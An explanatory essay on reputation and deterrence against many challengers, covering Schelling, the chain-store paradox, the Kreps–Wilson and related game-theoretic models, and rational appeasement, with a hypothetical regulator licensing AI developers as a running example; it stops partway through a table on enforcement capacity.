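# Reputation and deterrence when many challengers watch, from Schelling to AI developers

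## The claim that backing down invites other challengers

Deterrence is the attempt to prevent an act by threatening a penalty for it. Governments use it against armies, separatist movements, smugglers and companies, and most of the theory dates from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union threatened each other with nuclear war. The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that rivals who see a government fail to carry out a threat in one place will expect it to back down elsewhere. His is the best-known version of the argument, which American officials have used to defend wars and several political scientists have since called a myth.

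The *deterrer* is the government or other body that makes the threat. A *challenger* is a state, firm, separatist group or developer of artificial intelligence (AI) that may commit the forbidden act. A *watcher* is a possible future challenger that sees how the deterrer treats the present one. *Resolve* is willingness to accept the losses that come with carrying out a threat, and a *reputation for resolve* is what others believe about a deterrer's resolve because of its past behaviour. *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence*, a column from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, also includes past behaviour in its definition. An expectation that does not come from past behaviour is not reputation, such as a rival's expectation that a country will fight for its capital simply because any country would.

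A *bluff* is a threat that the deterrer would not carry out if challenged. Governments also make sincere threats and then change their minds when challenged. A watcher who sees only the retreat will have trouble telling the two apart.

### Why some threats need a reputation behind them

Schelling (1966) begins his second chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, by observing that nobody doubted federal troops would defend California, but he had heard French people doubt that American troops would defend France. A war over France would also have hurt the United States, and when a challenger defies a threat, a government may prefer not to carry it out if doing so would hurt itself. Greater strength does not remove this problem. But a threat that would hurt the deterrer still works if the challenger believes it, as when a pedestrian stops a truck by stepping in front of it.

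Schelling's remedy was to give up the option of retreat, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. The 7,000 American soldiers in West Berlin could not have beaten the Red Army, but he wrote that they could die there in a way that guaranteed the fighting would not stop with them. Without such a physical device, a government can pledge its reputation. Schelling read the Formosa resolution of 1955, in which the US Congress backed the defence of Taiwan, as a ceremonial pledge of this kind, aimed mainly at China and the Soviet Union, that strengthened an existing American obligation.

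The political scientist Jervis (2016), in *Thomas C. Schelling*, a memoir of his teacher, explained how the pledge works. The deterrer increases what it would lose by backing down. The challenger sees this, judges a retreat less likely, and so has more reason to give way. Jervis called the tactic dangerous because it depends on this larger loss. If the challenger goes ahead anyway, the deterrer must either fight or back down and take the larger loss.

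### The interdependence of commitments

Much of the harm from backing down is that it makes the deterrer's other threats less believable. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling gave this as the main reason for many American commitments abroad. He argued that the United States had to react in one place because otherwise the Soviets would not believe it would react elsewhere. This is the *interdependence of commitments*, the claim that keeping or breaking one commitment changes how much others believe the rest.

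Schelling illustrated the claim with an imaginary case. Suppose the United States let the Soviets take California. It could not then persuade them that Oregon, Florida or Maine was off limits. If it fought when they moved on Texas, they could fairly complain of a breach of promise, since they had learned the rule from the surrender of California. Yielding does harm in this story because it reveals, or seems to reveal, which class of things the deterrer will not fight for.

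Later critics liked to quote Schelling's use of the word "face" against him. Mitton (2015) points out in *Selling Schelling Short* that Schelling dismissed one kind of face, national pride, as frivolous and wanted to protect another, a country's reputation for action. Schelling wrote that the United States had lost thirty thousand dead in Korea to save face in this second sense, and that the loss was undoubtedly worth it because Soviet expectations about American behaviour were among the country's most valuable assets. He did not estimate how many later challenges the war had prevented.

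Schelling's other cases follow the same reasoning. The United States had no treaty with India when China attacked it in 1962, yet he thought Washington was nearly as committed as if it had signed one. Washington wanted to restrain China and preserve confidence in American deterrence as far away as Europe, and its commitment had little to do with any debt to India. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists still held Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese mainland. The United States might have been happier had the Communists taken it in 1949, but by 1958 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles maintained that Washington must not leave it under duress. The Western powers let the Berlin Wall stand when it went up in 1961, and Schelling judged that this "cost us something". He thought the same of Western inaction over Hungary in 1956.

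These cases show how American officials reasoned, or how Schelling thought they should, but they are much weaker evidence of what the watchers thought. He doesn't quote a Soviet or Chinese official who drew a lesson from an American retreat in any of them. On Korea, he conceded that no decisive evidence linked the North's attack to Secretary of State Dean Acheson's 1950 speech, which had left South Korea outside the American defence perimeter. The plainest example of a watcher is in a footnote and is more than two thousand years old. Rome had failed to defend its Spanish ally Saguntum against Hannibal. When Roman envoys then asked the Volciani, another people of Spain, to side with them, an elder advised them to seek allies where no one had heard of Saguntum. The elder was a prospective ally judging a broken promise of help, and an enemy weighing a threat may reason differently.

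### What Schelling did not claim

Schelling put many limits on the idea in the same chapter. He wrote that passing a solemn congressional resolution for every small piece of the world would "cheapen the currency". He doubted that the United States could ever identify itself with Pakistan as it did with Britain, however many treaties it signed. The expectations that matter are the adversary's, and neither side fully controls them. Some commitments are therefore tied together more strongly than others, and the deterrer can only partly decide which.

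The damage from a retreat also depends on what people expected beforehand. Schelling thought the Berlin Wall would have embarrassed Washington less if Washington had never made claims about East Berlin that seemed to rule a wall out. A government that does not mean to fight over something does well to lower expectations early, because an easy disclaimer in the middle of a crisis will convince nobody. Most commitments also have no clear threshold for punishment, so a challenger can use salami tactics, a series of steps each too small to provoke it. Elsewhere in the book, in a passage Mitton quotes, Schelling added that preserving face can justify some sacrifice and risk, but not every sacrifice on every occasion.

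Schelling's earlier *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) bears more directly on a deterrer with many challengers. It treats bargaining as a contest in which each side watches and interprets the other. In the version of the argument that Mitton quotes from *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a union negotiates with many employers, one of which has a single plant and deals only with that union. The union can stake its reputation by saying that a concession here would weaken it everywhere else. The employer cannot do the same because it has no other negotiations to point to. Schelling called these intersecting negotiations and distinguished them from continuous negotiations, in which the same two parties meet repeatedly and each concession changes what the other side will demand next time.

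Mitton argued that later scholars dropped these distinctions. In a 1997 survey, Paul Huth credited Schelling with a "strong" form of interdependence, in which past behaviour over a broad range of places strongly affects whether deterrence succeeds. Ted Hopf (1994), Jonathan Mercer (1996) and Daryl Press (2005) wrote books testing versions of the same doctrine, mostly against the historical record, and found little or nothing to support it. In Mercer's version, a state's conduct in the last crisis should govern what everyone expects of it in the next. Mitton argues that these findings refute a position Schelling never held, because Schelling's critics took his remarks about the Soviet-American rivalry for a general law. He thinks reputation is one component of credibility, alongside power and interests. It counts most between the same two opponents and less as the next case differs more from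 the last, until it counts for almost nothing. For example, a man learns a good deal about a bully by fighting him, somewhat less by watching him fight the man's twin, and less again by watching him fight a stranger.

The correction is mostly fair, but some of Schelling's own writing supports his critics. He wrote that the California principle was at work all over the world, and in a single sentence about India he moves from the Himalayas to Europe. Officials also believed the strong version, whether or not Schelling meant it. Mitton cites Dean Rusk, Secretary of State during the Vietnam War, who held that if America's commitment became unreliable, the communist world would draw conclusions that would almost certainly lead to a catastrophic war. Presidents Johnson and Nixon made similar statements. Jervis suggested that Schelling's logic may have persuaded decision-makers to behave as it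 described, so that the theory partly validated itself. If so, American leaders' frequent appeals to credibility are poor evidence that their rivals were tracking whether the United States backed down.

Mitton's reading also leaves open whether challengers learn from seeing another one succeed, which matters when there are many of them. In the Cold War cases, the most important audience was Moscow, which was usually also the challenger. With many separate challengers, backing down to one invites the others only if they draw a lesson from what they saw. Mitton treats the union's appeal to its reputation as a tactic within the present negotiation, and says that whether the other employers later learn anything from the outcome is beyond the scope of the argument.

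### Three questions that people run together

The dispute returned over Syria. In August 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons there a red line, meaning a limit that would bring a penalty if crossed. A year later Syrian forces killed about 1,400 people with sarin gas near Damascus. Supporters of air strikes said that inaction would damage American credibility everywhere, and critics said the same when Washington answered Russia's annexation of Crimea with sanctions instead of force, as War on the Rocks' *It is Time to Drive a Stake into the Heart* recounts. Opponents of the strikes replied that research had shown reputation to be an illusion, so there was nothing to protect. People also disagreed about whether the United States had backed down over Syria. Under threat of attack, Syria agreed to surrender its declared chemical stockpile. Mitton counts that as enforcing the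 red line, while others considered only the fact that the strikes never happened.

Both camps in that argument moved straight from a claim about what watchers believe to a conclusion about whether to bomb, skipping two steps that an example from AI makes easier to see. Suppose a government tells twelve AI developers that it will withdraw the licence of any firm that releases a model above a certain capability without an outside safety test. One firm does so anyway, and the other eleven watch to see how the government responds. Withdrawing the firm's licence would mean a long court case, lost tax revenue and the loss of a product that several ministries use.

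*Do watchers draw inferences about the deterrer's resolve?* If the government does nothing, the eleven watchers may conclude that the rule won't be enforced. Or they may conclude that the government spared this firm because ministries depend on it, which would give a small start-up no reason to expect the same treatment. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), a review of recent books, found that scholars were moving towards agreement that reputation matters under certain conditions, but still couldn't fully explain how observers form their judgements. Schwartz's doctoral dissertation, *Dovish Reputation Theory*, questions whether standing firm always improves a reputation for resolve more than backing down does.

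Watchers' inferences about a government's resolve may not determine what they do. A firm that thinks the government weak may still hold back, because it has no such model ready or because it fears its insurers more than the regulator. A firm that fully expects punishment may go ahead if the market is worth more than the licence. Two accounts of Saddam Hussein illustrate the difference between drawing an inference and acting on it. In *What American Credibility Myth?*, published in War on the Rocks, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo describe him drawing on more than two decades of American policy for his view that the American public would not tolerate heavy casualties. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, replying to them in War on the Rocks, argued that Saddam believed the United States would act against him and chose to resist anyway, so the threat failed even though it was credible.

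Whether a penalty is worth imposing depends on how much it changes behaviour. Suppose, with invented figures, that withdrawing the licence causes a loss of 10 and each further untested release a loss of 5. Leaving aside the penalty's effect on the first offender, punishment is then worthwhile only if it prevents more than two further releases. That means cutting the chance of a violation by more than about 18 percentage points, on average, across the eleven watchers. A smaller effect could be real and still not justify the penalty. Frank Harvey and Mitton, in a book that Air University Press reviewed, argued that under some conditions reputations matter and, as a separate claim, that they are worth fighting for. Schelling's view of Vietnam also depended on whether the goal justified the costs. According to Mitton, he at first supported a limited American involvement, but by 1967 he wanted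 the United States to withdraw because the costs had grown too high.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different questions. Formal models show only what would follow if watchers reasoned in a given way. In laboratory games, researchers can see whether players who watch a deterrer yield then challenge it more often, though the players risk only a few dollars. Historians can use diplomatic archives to find out what leaders said in private about a rival's past, which helps show what they inferred from it. Survey experiments also test inference, by changing one detail of a deterrer's record and asking people what they now expect. Statistical studies of disputes between states, and of governments facing separatists, track actual challenges, but they usually miss challengers who were successfully deterred.

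Trials in which police concentrate punishment on a few offenders measure behaviour directly when the authorities cannot punish everyone, but the subjects are street offenders rather than corporations with lawyers. US technology sanctions and the first penalties against AI developers do involve corporations, but there are few cases, and nobody can observe what the same firms would have done if the government had acted differently.

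## How a reputation deters a sequence of challengers

Economists came to Schelling's problem through price wars. A large firm that sells below cost whenever a rival opens nearby loses money each time, so the practice makes sense only if seeing it deters other rivals. In the 1970s the German economist Reinhard Selten built a small model to test whether it could. He found that it could not if the players were fully rational and knew everything about one another's interests. Much of the later theory of reputation began as an attempt to find conditions under which his result would not hold.

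### Selten's twenty towns

Selten (1974) circulated the model in a working paper, *The Chain Store Paradox*, and published it in 1978. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and each town has one businessman who could open a competing shop. The 20 decide one after another, and everyone sees every decision. A businessman who stays out earns 1 by investing his money elsewhere, and the store earns 5 in his town. If he opens a shop, the store can accept him, and both earn 2, or it can start a price war, and both earn 0. The store is the deterrer and the businessmen are the challengers. Economists call them the incumbent and the entrants, and say the incumbent acquiesces when it accepts an entrant.

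An obvious plan for the store is to fight the first few entrants to deter the rest. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, gives an example of how this could pay. If seven price wars keep the next nine competitors out, the store earns 45 in those nine towns alone, more than the 40 it would earn by accepting all 20 competitors.

Selten's argument against the plan starts in the last town. No later competitors remain to deter, and a price war would earn the store 0 while accepting the entrant would earn it 2, so it will accept him. The twentieth competitor can work this out, and he enters because he earns 2 by entering and 1 by staying out. In the nineteenth town, a price war would make sense only if it deterred the twentieth competitor. Since he will enter anyway, the store accepts the nineteenth competitor too, and he enters. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward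 induction, applies to the eighteenth town and so on back to the first. All 20 competitors enter, the store never fights, and it earns 40 instead of the 100 it could have earned had everyone stayed out.

Selten accepted the logic but did not think that well-informed people would behave this way. The chain-store paradox is this mismatch between theory and plausible behaviour, which he called a "disturbing disagreement". He explained it by arguing that people make decisions at several levels of rationality, so a manager can understand the induction and still not act on it.

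If the induction held for governments, a government that would rather not punish could gain nothing by punishing, no matter how many challengers were watching. Schelling would then be wrong to treat commitments as interdependent, at least in any series of challenges with a known end.

### A small doubt about the incumbent

The induction requires both rational players and common knowledge that a price war costs the store more than peace does. Common knowledge means that every entrant is certain of this, is certain that all the others are certain of it, and so on without limit.

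Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed dropping the assumption that players predict one another perfectly. Instead, each player would assign his own probabilities to what the others will do later and choose accordingly. With Selten's payoffs, a fight lowers the store's payoff by 2 and each later competitor who stays out raises it by 3, so the store benefits from fighting if it expects a fight to keep out more than two thirds of a competitor on average. But this does not explain where the store's estimate comes from.

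Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, derived the entrants' reactions instead of assuming them. They kept the sequence of entrants and the assumption of full rationality, but made the entrants slightly unsure which of two types the incumbent is. A weak incumbent prefers peace in any single market, while a strong one prefers to fight, perhaps because its costs are unusually low or its owner enjoys being tough. The incumbent knows its own type, but the entrants start with a small probability that it is strong and revise that probability as they watch.

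An entrant gets 0 if it stays out, b if it enters and the incumbent acquiesces, and b − 1 if it enters and the incumbent fights, where b is between 0 and 1. A weak incumbent gets a if the entrant stays out, 0 if it acquiesces and −1 if it fights, where a is greater than 1. A strong incumbent gets 0 from fighting and −1 from acquiescing, so it always fights. Selten's payoffs fit this scheme after a change of units, with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5.

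The number b measures how tempting it is to enter. It is the gain from entering without a fight, divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from a fight. An entrant stays out if it thinks the chance of a fight is greater than b.

Let n be the number of entrants left, including the one now deciding, and let p be the probability that they currently give to the incumbent being strong. Kreps and Wilson found an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player does the best it can against the others, with these rules:

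- The entrant stays out if p is greater than bⁿ and enters if p is less than bⁿ. If the two are equal, it stays out with probability 1/a.
- A weak incumbent acquiesces to the last entrant. Before that, it fights for certain if p is at least bⁿ⁻¹. If p is lower, it fights with probability (1 − bⁿ⁻¹)p / ((1 − p)bⁿ⁻¹).
- If nobody enters, p stays the same. If the incumbent acquiesces, p drops to 0 for good. If it fights, p becomes bⁿ⁻¹ or stays where it was, whichever is higher (unless it had already dropped to 0).

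Under the middle rule, a weak incumbent fights with a set probability because, when p is low, neither always fighting nor always giving way can be an equilibrium. If entrants expected a weak incumbent always to give way, a single fight would convince them that it was strong and keep the rest out, so a weak incumbent would want to fight. If they expected it always to fight, they would learn nothing from a fight. The next entrant would be as doubtful as the last, and the incumbent would have taken a loss for no gain. In equilibrium, the weak incumbent fights just often enough that a fight raises p to exactly bⁿ⁻¹, where the next entrant is indifferent between entering and staying out. That entrant stays out with probability 1/a, which gives the incumbent an expected gain of a × 1/a = 1, equal to what it loses by fighting.

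The total chance that the incumbent fights, either because it is strong or because it is weak but fights anyway, is therefore p/bⁿ⁻¹. An entrant stays out when this chance is greater than b, or equivalently when p > bⁿ.

### Twenty entrants and a one per cent doubt

With Selten's payoffs, 20 entrants and an initial p of 0.01, the first 14 entrants stay out and the fifteenth is the first to test the incumbent. When seven entrants are left, b⁷ is about 0.008, which is below 0.01, so the next one stays out. When six are left, b⁶ is about 0.016, which is above 0.01, so the next one comes in. The table shows the case in which every later entrant also comes in and the incumbent fights each one.

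| Entrants left (n) | Belief that the incumbent is strong (p) | Threshold (bⁿ) | Chance that a weak incumbent fights | Total chance of a fight | The entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 8 | 0.01 | 0.004 or less | 1 | 1 | stays out |
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.64 | 0.64 | stays out |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.31 | 0.32 | enters |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.48 | 0.50 | is indifferent |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.47 | 0.50 | is indifferent |
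| 3 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.43 | 0.50 | is indifferent |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 | is indifferent |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | is indifferent |

When the fifteenth entrant comes in, the incumbent acquiesces with a probability of 68 per cent. If it does, everyone knows that it is weak, and the last five enter without opposition. If it fights, the probability that entrants assign to its being strong triples to about 3 per cent, and the next entrant stays out two times in three.

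A weak incumbent expects to more than double its earnings when challengers are unsure of its type. In Selten's units, it earns 5 in each of the first 14 towns and expects an average of 2 in each of the last six, for a total of 82. If challengers were certain it was weak, it would earn 40. The extra 42 comes from the first 14 towns, where it fights no price wars because nobody challenges it.

Adding entrants lengthens the period in which none of them enters. With 100 entrants, the first 94 would stay out, and the testing would still begin when six remained. With only six entrants, the first would enter immediately. In this model, having more future challengers makes a bluff stronger, because the incumbent loses more by being found out. With eight or more entrants left, the threat to fight is hardly a bluff, because even a weak incumbent would fight with that many towns still at risk, and the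 entrants know it. It would not fight over one town for its own sake.

The size of the doubt matters little, and far less than the temptation to enter. If entrants gave the strong type a chance of one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, testing would start when nine remained instead of six. But suppose an entrant would gain nine times as much from going unpunished as it would lose in a fight, so that b is 0.9. With the same one per cent doubt, the incumbent would need at least 44 prospective entrants to keep the first one out. With 20, the first would enter, facing only about a 7 per cent chance of a fight. A regulator whose fines are small beside the profits from an offence is in this position, and may not have enough firms watching to deter offences.

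The incumbent also has to care enough about the future for reputation to deter entrants. Kreps and Wilson considered an incumbent that values a payoff in the next market at only a fraction of the same payoff now. If that fraction is below 1/(a + 1), a weak incumbent gives way to the first entrant and the reputation effect disappears. With Selten's payoffs, the threshold is 0.4. An official who expects to leave office before the next challenge may discount future payoffs that heavily, even if the government as a whole should not.

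### Entrants who differ, and entrants who cannot be deterred

In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) published a companion model in the same journal issue. They wanted to answer economists who doubted that firms ever cut prices to drive out rivals, on the grounds that it costs too much. They pointed to shipping lines that had sent "fighting ships" against newcomers, and to the price wars against Procter & Gamble's Folger's coffee in the eastern United States, which may have helped keep it out of New York City. They admitted it was hard to tell whether any firm had cut prices to deter later entrants.

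In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the incumbent always prefers peace in a single market, but the cost of a fight can take any value in a range, and only the incumbent knows it. The entrants also suspect there is a small chance that they have misjudged the incumbent and that it fights every time. Milgrom and Roberts found that an incumbent willing to fight with a given number of markets still under threat will also fight when more are under threat, and that incumbents with higher costs begin to fight as the number grows. They expected this to hold well beyond price wars, writing that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it.

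They also cap how many times an incumbent who always fights will have to fight. Suppose every entrant could earn elsewhere at least three quarters of what unopposed entry would bring, and would get nothing if the incumbent fought. If entrants initially see about a one in a thousand chance that the incumbent is the type that always fights, at most four will ever enter. At one in a million the limit is nine, and at one in a billion it is 14. The limit does not depend on the total number of potential entrants.

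Milgrom and Roberts also allowed for challengers who will go ahead even if they are sure of punishment. Suppose that a share s of entrants are of this kind, and that the incumbent gives the next market a weight of r relative to the present one. The unit of money here is the extra profit from an unchallenged market compared with a shared one. In a very long series, the most that an incumbent would pay for each fight is r(1 − s) / (1 − r(1 − s)). With r at 0.9, this is 9 units if every entrant can be deterred, about 2.6 if a fifth cannot be, and about 0.8 if half cannot be. A reputation is much less valuable when it deters only some challengers, because the incumbent has fewer unchallenged markets and must keep paying to fight the entrants it can't deter.

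In one respect, an incumbent can more easily handle many challengers who each appear once than a single challenger who keeps coming back. Kreps and Wilson studied the case where the incumbent is also unsure how much a fight would hurt the challenger. A challenger who returns repeatedly can build its own reputation for toughness, so the two sides play a game of chicken, each taking losses while waiting for the other to give in. A challenger who plays only once has no later encounter in which to use such a reputation, so it usually stays out if a fight would hurt it. A large firm that expects to deal with a regulator for decades may therefore have a reason to resist that a small firm with one product lacks.

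### Deterring a challenger who knows the truth

An incumbent can deter a challenger who knows it would rather not fight, provided that later challengers may be unsure of this. Milgrom and Roberts give an example with two entrants. The first to decide knows that the incumbent prefers sharing the market to fighting, and the incumbent thinks there is an even chance that the second knows it too. Keeping an entrant out is worth 1 to the incumbent, a fight costs it 0.2, and sharing the market brings 0. If the incumbent gives way to the first entrant, the second will certainly enter. If it fights, the second will stay out if it is in doubt. Fighting therefore costs 0.2 and gives an even chance of gaining 1, for an average profit of 0.3. The incumbent would fight, so the first entrant stays out.

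This resembles the position of Schelling's union, which could resist one employer by pointing to all the others. The least informed future challenger matters most. A developer with excellent contacts in government might know that the minister dreads a court case and still expect to be prosecuted, because other developers don't know it.

Trockel thought that doubt about the store's motives was realistic but didn't solve Selten's puzzle, because Selten's players had no such doubt. He instead had the store secretly commit to a response to entry before the competitor decides whether to enter, which he thought left Selten's decision problem essentially unchanged. Deterrence across many towns then becomes one possible equilibrium, even though everybody knows that the store would rather accept a competitor than fight it. Accepting every competitor is also an equilibrium, so rational players in his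 version could sustain deterrence but might not.

### How far a patient deterrer can count on its reputation

The Kreps–Wilson result depends on a particular equilibrium, and games of this kind often have several. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989), Drew Fudenberg and David Levine studied a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each concerned only with a single encounter. Suppose the opponents think there is some chance, however small, that this player is a type that always takes a certain action, such as fighting. Fudenberg and Levine proved that if the player is patient enough, it earns at least nearly as much in every equilibrium as it would by publicly binding itself to that action. Opponents' slight suspicion that a patient deterrer always fights can therefore give it much of the benefit of Schelling's burned bridge.

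The proof counts how many entrants would challenge an incumbent who always fights. An entrant comes in only if it thinks the chance of a fight is no more than b. If the incumbent then fights, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, multiplies the probability that it is the always-fighting type by at least 1/b. With b at 0.5, each fight at least doubles that probability, so six fights raise it from 1 per cent to at least 64 per cent. A seventh entrant would then think a fight more likely than not and would stay out. At most six of the 20 entrants can therefore come in, and in Selten's units the incumbent earns at least 14 × 5 = 70. A weak incumbent could copy this strategy, so it must earn at least 70 in any equilibrium.

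This calculation holds whatever other types of incumbent the entrants consider possible, provided they do not rule out the type that always fights and they see what the incumbent did.

### When watchers see the record badly

In the chain-store game, everyone observes every fight and every surrender. But governments often settle cases in private, and outsiders may see only that a firm withdrew a product, not whether anyone had threatened the firm. Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson modelled such cases in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2004), in which a long-lived player chooses an action in each period and the others see only a public signal that depends partly on chance.

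They proved that under fairly general conditions a player cannot keep up a false reputation for ever. When watchers are almost sure that a deterrer is tough, it can let one offender off at little risk, because they will put the lenient outcome down to bad luck. A deterrer that is not tough will do this from time to time. Over a long enough series, lenient outcomes turn up more often than they would with a tough deterrer, and the watchers learn that this one is not tough.

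This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's theorem, which concerns the total payoff of a patient player, who may collect most of the benefit long before the reputation wears out. But the theorem gives a government little reason to expect a few early punishments to deter challengers for decades. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson suggested that a reputation could last if the player's type might change, so that watchers always had something new to learn. Elections have this effect on governments. They also make the record of earlier governments less informative, so a new president may have to punish challengers to earn a reputation that the previous one already had.

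### How much the results depend on the assumptions

Kreps and Wilson assumed that the incumbent is either strong in every market or weak in every market. If the store's preference for fighting varied independently from one town to the next, the second entrant would learn nothing from a price war in the first town, and the reputation effect would vanish. Because the model assumes this link between towns, it cannot prove Schelling's claim that commitments are interdependent, but it does show how much deterrence follows once watchers believe that one hidden trait governs all the cases. Mitton's point about dissimilar cases is an objection to the assumption that the towns are linked in this way.

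In this model, a single retreat takes p to zero, and no number of later fights can restore it, because a strong incumbent never gives way. Kreps and Wilson acknowledged that reputation in their model is fragile, and observed that this fragility seems to be part of what makes it powerful. Real deterrers that are willing to punish sometimes fail to, because a court blocks them or the evidence is poor. Watchers who know this should treat a retreat as evidence of weakness, but not proof. The deterrer then loses less by retreating, so it has less reason to fight.

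Kreps and Wilson also assumed that a fight never makes the incumbent look weaker, which they needed to rule out other equilibria. In one of these, two entrants, each with b at 0.5, initially believe the incumbent is strong with a probability of two thirds. The first enters, and the incumbent acquiesces whether it is strong or weak, because the second would take a fight as a sign of weakness and enter too. Kreps and Wilson dismissed this as not very sensible, and for price wars they are probably right. It is easier to imagine in politics, where observers sometimes read a harsh response to a minor provocation as a sign of insecurity.

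Selten's induction depends on a known end, but that end matters less than one might expect. Milgrom and Roberts analysed a series of entrants that never ends, in which everyone knows that the incumbent prefers peace. With Selten's payoffs, if the incumbent values the next town at more than 40 per cent of the present one, there is an equilibrium in which it would fight any entrant and nobody enters. In another, everybody enters and it never fights. There are infinitely many others, including some in which it lets in, say, every tenth entrant and keeps out the rest. Regulators rarely know who their last challenger will be, so they may be able to deter challengers even if everyone knows they would rather not fight, though one cannot then predict from theory alone whether they will.

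A more basic objection is that the result depends on which small doubt the theorist assumes. Kreps and Wilson suspected that a theorist could make a long game come out in almost any way by choosing the right small uncertainty, and they added that game theory offers no help in choosing it. A theorist who assumes a small chance that the government always punishes will get deterrence, but a different assumption may not give that result. Fudenberg and Levine's theorem leaves theorists less freedom when a patient deterrer faces one-time challengers, but watchers must still believe that a government that always punishes could exist.

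Robert Wilson returned to the subject in *Deterrence in Oligopolistic Competition* (1987), written for a National Research Council workshop on preventing nuclear war. He wrote that the effects of private information grow with the number of encounters, but he doubted that results about firms would carry over to states. He thought the models more useful for refuting general claims, and they do refute the claim that a deterrer who dislikes punishing must lose credibility as its challengers multiply. In all these models, though, the challengers come one at a time, and the incumbent always has the means to fight the next one.

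## Many challengers at once and too few resources to punish them all

In Selten's game the store meets one businessman at a time, so a price war in one town can deter those who have yet to decide. If all 20 must decide at once, nobody is left to deter by the time the store responds, so a store that prefers not to fight accepts everyone who enters. The businessmen expect this, and if they see only a 1 per cent chance that the store is strong, they all enter. The store then earns 40, whereas it could expect 82 if the same 20 decided one at a time.

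Real contests usually overlap without starting at the same time. Several AI developers might break a rule in the same month, and each would watch the court cases against the others while its own continued. In *Reputation in the Simultaneous Play of Multiple Opponents*, Fudenberg and Kreps (1987) modelled an incumbent facing several entrants at once, each of which competes only with the incumbent but observes every contest. They found conditions under which the incumbent's reputation can dominate play much as it does when entrants arrive one at a time. In other versions of the model, adding simultaneous entrants has a very different effect.

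### Contests that run side by side

Suppose a regulator is suing several firms, and each suit costs it 1 a month until one side gives up. All the firms see every suit. If the regulator drops one, the others conclude that it is weak and hold out until it drops theirs too. With one suit, another month costs the regulator 1 and gives it one chance that a firm will give up. With ten suits, both the cost and the number of chances are ten times as large, so the regulator has no more reason to persist against ten firms than against one. The number of challengers matters much more to the chain store because one price war can protect many towns, whereas this regulator must pay for every suit it wants to win.

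Now suppose firms that gave up could break the rule again as soon as the regulator looked weak. Once seven of the ten have given up, the regulator is paying 3 a month, and dropping a suit would undo those seven victories as well as lose the remaining cases. It therefore has much more reason to persist than a regulator whose victories are permanent, and the last three firms, who know this, have less reason to hold out.

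A deterrer may also prefer that challengers not see one another's contests. *Reputation in the Simultaneous Play of Multiple Opponents* shows that incumbents can do better when each entrant sees only its own contest than when reputation dominates play, and Selten's payoffs help explain why. Suppose the store is weak, but the businessmen think there is a 60 per cent chance that it is strong, and five of the 20 will enter whatever happens. If nobody sees anyone else's contest, the other 15 stay out, the store accepts the five, and it earns 85. If everyone sees everything and the five come first, the store must fight all of them to keep the other 15 out, and it earns 75.

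With a 1 per cent suspicion, publicity works better for the deterrer, because isolated businessmen would all enter. A deterrer therefore benefits from secrecy if challengers already fear it and from publicity if it still has to frighten them. A feared regulator has a motive to settle quietly with the one firm it cannot deter, as long as the settlement does not leak.

### Conceding to one challenger to deter another

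In all these examples the deterrer has enough resources for the next fight. The political scientist Daniel Treisman dropped that assumption in *Rational Appeasement* (2004). He treated the chain-store models of 1982 as the formal argument against concessions, and showed that it fails when a state has limited resources and faces several challenges. Conceding in one place may then preserve the resources the state needs to deter challengers in another.

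Suppose a regulator has enough staff for only one large prosecution. A small firm has released an untested AI model, and letting it off would do the public 3 units of harm. A larger firm is considering a release that would do 10 units of harm. The larger firm would gain 30 from its release and lose 100 if prosecuted. If the regulator prosecutes the small firm, the larger one knows that no staff are left and goes ahead. If the regulator lets the small firm off, the larger one doubts the regulator's resolve and lowers its estimate of the chance of prosecution, say from 90 per cent to 60. Its expected loss of 60 still exceeds its gain of 30, so it holds back. Letting the small firm off damages the regulator's reputation, but using up its staff on that firm would have led to the greater harm.

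This works only if the second offence matters more than the first and the regulator has enough credibility left to prevent it. If the larger firm's estimate had fallen below 30 per cent, the regulator would have conceded to the small firm and still failed to deter the larger one. Treisman found that in some versions of his models, the state deters in some equilibria and appeases in others. Only the appeasement equilibria exist when fighting takes a lot of resources, when the stakes are high, or when the stakes are low and so not worth a fight. In the example above, raising the harm from the larger firm's release from 10 to 50 strengthens the argument for letting the small firm off.

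Treisman illustrates his model with imperial Britain and Spain under Philip IV. Around 1900 Britain gave way to the United States in several disputes in the Americas, which allowed it to concentrate its navy closer to home as Germany built a fleet. Philip IV's Spain fought the Dutch, the French and others, partly to protect its reputation, and exhausted itself. These cases make it hard to argue that a state with many enemies should always fight the first one, but two cases chosen to illustrate a model can't show how often concessions succeed.

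Treisman's argument also requires watchers to understand why the deterrer conceded. A government can announce that it is saving its resources for a more serious offence, but so can a government that never intends to punish anyone.

### Ten challengers and one punishment

A deterrer can be overstretched even if it has never fought anyone. *Enforcement capacity* is the number of offenders it can punish in a given period, and when that number is fixed, each offender makes punishment less likely for the rest. Kleiman (2009), in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, compared this to a classroom. A teacher with a quiet class can give her full attention to a boy who throws a spitball, but in an unruly class she is busy breaking up a fight, and he learns that he can get away with it. The same teacher and children can end up with either a quiet class or an unruly one.

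Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) formalized this in *The dynamics of deterrence*. A small example with invented numbers has the same structure. Ten firms can each gain 30 by breaking a rule. The penalty is 100, and the regulator detects every violation but can punish only one firm per period, chosen at random from the violators.

| Firms that violate | Chance of punishment for each | Expected penalty | Expected net gain from violating |
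|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100 | −70 |
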